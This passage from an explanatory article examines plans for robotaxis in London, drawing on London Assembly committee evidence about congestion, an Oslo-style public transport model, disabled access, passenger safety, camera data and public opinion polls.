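London might see a smaller effect, because it already has more than 100,000 minicab drivers and robotaxis would take many rides from them. But it also has more bus and Tube passengers who could switch to robotaxis.

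Comparable measurements for robotaxis are scarce. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, told the committee that they had increased congestion. Wolmar says much of the increase came from overcautious cars stopping in the road while their software determined how to proceed. He had cycled past one in London that was blocking a single-lane street, apparently because it could not determine whether a parking car was in its way. Both accounts are anecdotal, but even a short stop can matter in a narrow street. If a robotaxi delays a bus carrying 40 people by three minutes, the passengers lose two hours in total.

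Many cars can also stop at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions. Waymo said its software could handle unlit signals but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and the number of simultaneous requests created a backlog. The company suspended its service.

A Waymo has already driven into an active crime scene in Harlesden, London, according to *Norway offers lessons for London on self driving taxis* (Jaffer, 2026). Waymo's London cars have specialists at the wheel, so the incident alone does not show whether the software or the person made the mistake. The committee heard further evidence of "disjointed interactions" between the cars and emergency crews.

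### Ableman's warning and the companies' reply

Thomas Ableman, TfL's former director of strategy and innovation, told the June hearing that, at best, the companies' plan would produce another private hire fleet like Uber's, but without a limited supply of drivers to restrain its growth. He expects operators to send cars where demand is highest, which is also where the roads are busiest. The cars would delay buses, more bus passengers would drive instead, and the extra traffic would delay the buses further.

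According to Open Council Network, Waymo and Freenow replied at the next hearing that they try to keep their cars busy and minimise empty miles. They also said robotaxis could serve areas where people struggle to get a ride. Danny O'Gorman, Freenow's general manager, said robotaxis could supplement taxis and minicabs by filling gaps at peak times.

The companies have a fairly weak financial reason to avoid empty miles. At the earlier estimate of 20p a mile, a car driving around Soho at 8 mph costs £1.60 an hour to run, probably less than parking there. London's congestion charge is a flat daily fee, so it doesn't discourage circling once it has been paid. Adam Millard-Ball argued in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (2019) that it would often be cheaper for self-driving cars to cruise than to park.

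The extra cars O'Gorman plans for peak times would help people who cannot get a taxi, but London's streets often have the least room for more traffic at those hours.

Ableman thinks the city has time to prepare because the technology is still too expensive for any company to put large numbers of robotaxis on the streets. The traffic calculation supports his view for the near term. His point about expense is less reassuring, since the rough figures given earlier suggest that a driverless ride would already cost less than an ordinary Uber. If so, permits and the supply of cars limit the number of robotaxis more than cost does, and more permits could follow quickly once the first company has one.

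Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, told the same hearing that ministers and TfL need legal powers to control the number of cars. A cap would be the simplest option and would limit the harm, but it would not stop the permitted cars from crowding into the West End.

### The Oslo model

Ableman would rather London copied Oslo, where self-driving vehicles are part of the public transport network. He said they run mainly where public transport is worst and take people to railway and bus hubs. Someone in an outer suburb could then catch a train instead of driving the whole way.

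According to Open Council Network, transport consultant Nick Reed told the committee that this could suit outer London, where the 80% target is hardest to meet. Many people there live too far from a station to walk, and too few live on any one road to fill a frequent bus.

Low demand also makes the service expensive. The earlier estimate was £11.40 per driverless ride, assuming 18 rides a day. At a bus fare of about £1.90, six people would have to share each ride to cover that, and a vehicle that seats six would probably cost more than an ordinary car. In a quiet suburb it might carry one or two. TfL already subsidises buses and might decide to subsidise these services too, but a company seeking profit would choose a busy area like Soho.

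Oslo's trials are better evidence that a transport authority can run such a service than that the service persuades people to leave their cars at home. A London trial could test whether it replaces car journeys by asking passengers how they used to make the trip. On 3 December the London Assembly asked the mayor and TfL to research a model led by public transport (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026).

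### Disabled passengers

Robotaxis could give some disabled people more independence. A blind passenger with a guide dog, for example, would not have to worry about a driver illegally refusing the dog. Someone who cannot drive could travel without asking a relative for a lift. Witnesses at the first hearing agreed that disabled people could gain if fares fell a long way and the cars were part of a wider network.

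The London Assembly Transport Committee found that none of the cars in London's robotaxi trials was wheelchair accessible, and that the companies planned to remove the driver who could help people in and out. Every black cab has to be able to carry a wheelchair, but most minicabs can't, so a wheelchair user who needs a ramp already has few choices on Uber.

Other passengers need a driver's help. Suppose a woman can move from her wheelchair into a car seat but cannot lift the folded chair into the boot. A minicab driver can lift it for her, but a driverless Mustang would have no one to do it.

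Since 2022 the law has required taxi and minicab drivers to give disabled passengers reasonable help at no extra charge. A driverless car would need another way to provide this help, such as staff at busy pick-up points or an option to book a car with an attendant.

Navi Sunnia of the disability group Transport for All and Rebecca Posner of the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers told the committee that the benefits would appear only if companies designed the whole service for disabled people from the start. They wanted automatic ramps, wheelchair fixings and handholds within reach. Some operators had consulted disabled users, but there was no common standard, and TfL had spoken little to disability groups about the cars.

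Wayve adds its software to ordinary cars, which makes wheelchair access harder to provide. Adding cameras to a Mustang is much easier than adding a ramp and enough headroom for someone sitting in a wheelchair. The company could fit its software to an accessible van instead, but it has not announced one for London.

Disabled people also encounter robotaxis as pedestrians. Witnesses discussed whether the software detects some people less reliably than others, and Siddartha Khastgir, the Warwick safety researcher, said training data needed to represent the full range of people on the street. Campaigners interviewed by Giles (2026) in *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* called the technology a diversion from making public transport accessible. Developing robotaxis need not conflict with that aim, but step-free stations help people who could never afford regular taxis.

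### Travelling alone

A robotaxi passenger cannot be attacked by a driver, or by an impostor using a driver's account. This is a real advantage, because impostors once drove thousands of Uber trips in London.

Passengers would still face dangers from other people or from their own health. The committee "did not hear convincing proposals" for protecting someone who is assaulted or coerced, or who has a medical emergency. A man could follow a woman into the car, or stand in front of it to stop it moving. A driver who saw this could intervene, drive off or call the police.

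An emergency button connected to remote staff would help passengers who could press it, but would do little for someone having a stroke. Staff could watch passengers through cameras, but that would be expensive. In the earlier cost estimate, each remote worker looked after ten cars, and a worker helping one car through roadworks could not also watch the passengers in the other nine.

Driverless cars could help teenagers a lot, particularly where there is no late bus. Waymo began offering accounts to 14- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix in 2025. But a car that takes a 15-year-old home from a party could as easily take her to an adult who is exploiting her. A driver might notice that she was frightened, whereas a remote worker might have no reason to check on her.

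TfL could ask companies how quickly they answer an emergency call, who can stop the car and where they would send it. It could then test the answers by staging emergencies with actors before any member of the public rides alone.

### Cameras and personal data

Robotaxis need cameras to drive, and those cameras record people who never agreed to it, such as a family walking past or a patient leaving a clinic. The app records where the passenger goes. Any cameras inside the car can help staff respond to an assault, but they also film ordinary conversations and people asleep.

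The operators told the committee they would comply with data protection law, anonymise data where possible and delete it quickly. It is unclear how these commitments would apply to footage that a company wants to keep for training, since a recording of a rare scene may be useful for years.

Police may want the footage as well. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that American police had obtained warrants for video from self-driving cars, including in cases that did not involve the cars. Access to this footage could help solve serious crimes, but it would also turn a large taxi fleet into a network of moving security cameras, without the local debate that usually takes place before fixed cameras are installed.

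TfL would need to know how far robotaxis drive empty, where they stop and how often they block buses. Operators could report totals for each street and hour, which would give TfL this information without identifying or tracking passengers.

### What Londoners think

YouGov surveyed 1,053 adults in London between 12 and 19 June 2026, before TfL licensed the Wayve cars. The Greater London Authority, the city's government, published the results in *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026). YouGov described the vehicles as self-driving cars "operated for a ridesharing company" and asked whether people supported or opposed their use in London "in principle".

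Opponents outnumbered supporters by 42% to 29%, and more people were strongly opposed (23%) than strongly in favour (7%). Another 23% took neither side and 6% didn't know. The 13-point gap is well outside its margin of error, which is about five points for a sample of this size.

Among respondents, 29% thought they were likely to use the cars and 61% thought they were unlikely to. Only 17% trusted the companies with their personal data. Support was higher among men, people aged 35 to 49, private renters and people in inner London.

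The survey also asked for people's main concerns, allowing up to three:

| Concern | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Response to unexpected situations | 48% |
| Road danger or collisions | 41% |
| System failure | 39% |
| No human driver | 28% |
| New technology, not fully tested | 28% |
| Job losses | 25% |
| Cybersecurity | 13% |
| Cost | 12% |
| Privacy | 7% |
| Congestion | 6% |

In the London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026), Caroline Russell, the committee's chair, called the strength of opposition "concerning" and urged the government and TfL to take it seriously. Wright goes further and suggests that Londoners support the committee's approach of putting the mayor's transport strategy first. The survey is weak evidence for that. It had no question about the strategy, and congestion, one of the committee's chief worries, came last among the named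 concerns. This may be partly because respondents could give only three answers, so those worried about being hit by a car had less room to mention traffic jams.

Other surveys also found that people were wary. The vehicle data company HPI found that 79% of Londoners would not trust a driverless car or feel comfortable in one, although Londoners were still the most trusting people in the country (London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* (2026)). In Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026), a slim majority of British adults could name at least one benefit, but the most common single answer was that there were none.

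Few of these people can have been judging from experience. In a March survey of 1,000 UK residents, 11.5% said they had ridden in a self-driving vehicle, but follow-up questions reduced the figure to 6% (Moran, 2026, *I have been in a driverless car… probably!*). Some respondents had presumably counted cars with driver assistance as self-driving.

Opinion of robotaxis can improve as the cars become familiar, as it did in San Francisco. Polls by the local political group GrowSF found that voters' support for robotaxis in the city rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025. Many voters will have tried a Waymo by then, and nearly all will have seen one. The polls do not prove that riding in the cars changed people's minds, because the service also improved and Cruise, the rival whose car had dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, had left the streets.

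Comparing riders with everyone else would not settle it either, since people who already like the idea are the first to book. YouGov could learn more by asking the same Londoners again after some of them have used the cars. Even then, people who have ridden only with a safety driver may not know how they would feel alone in the car.
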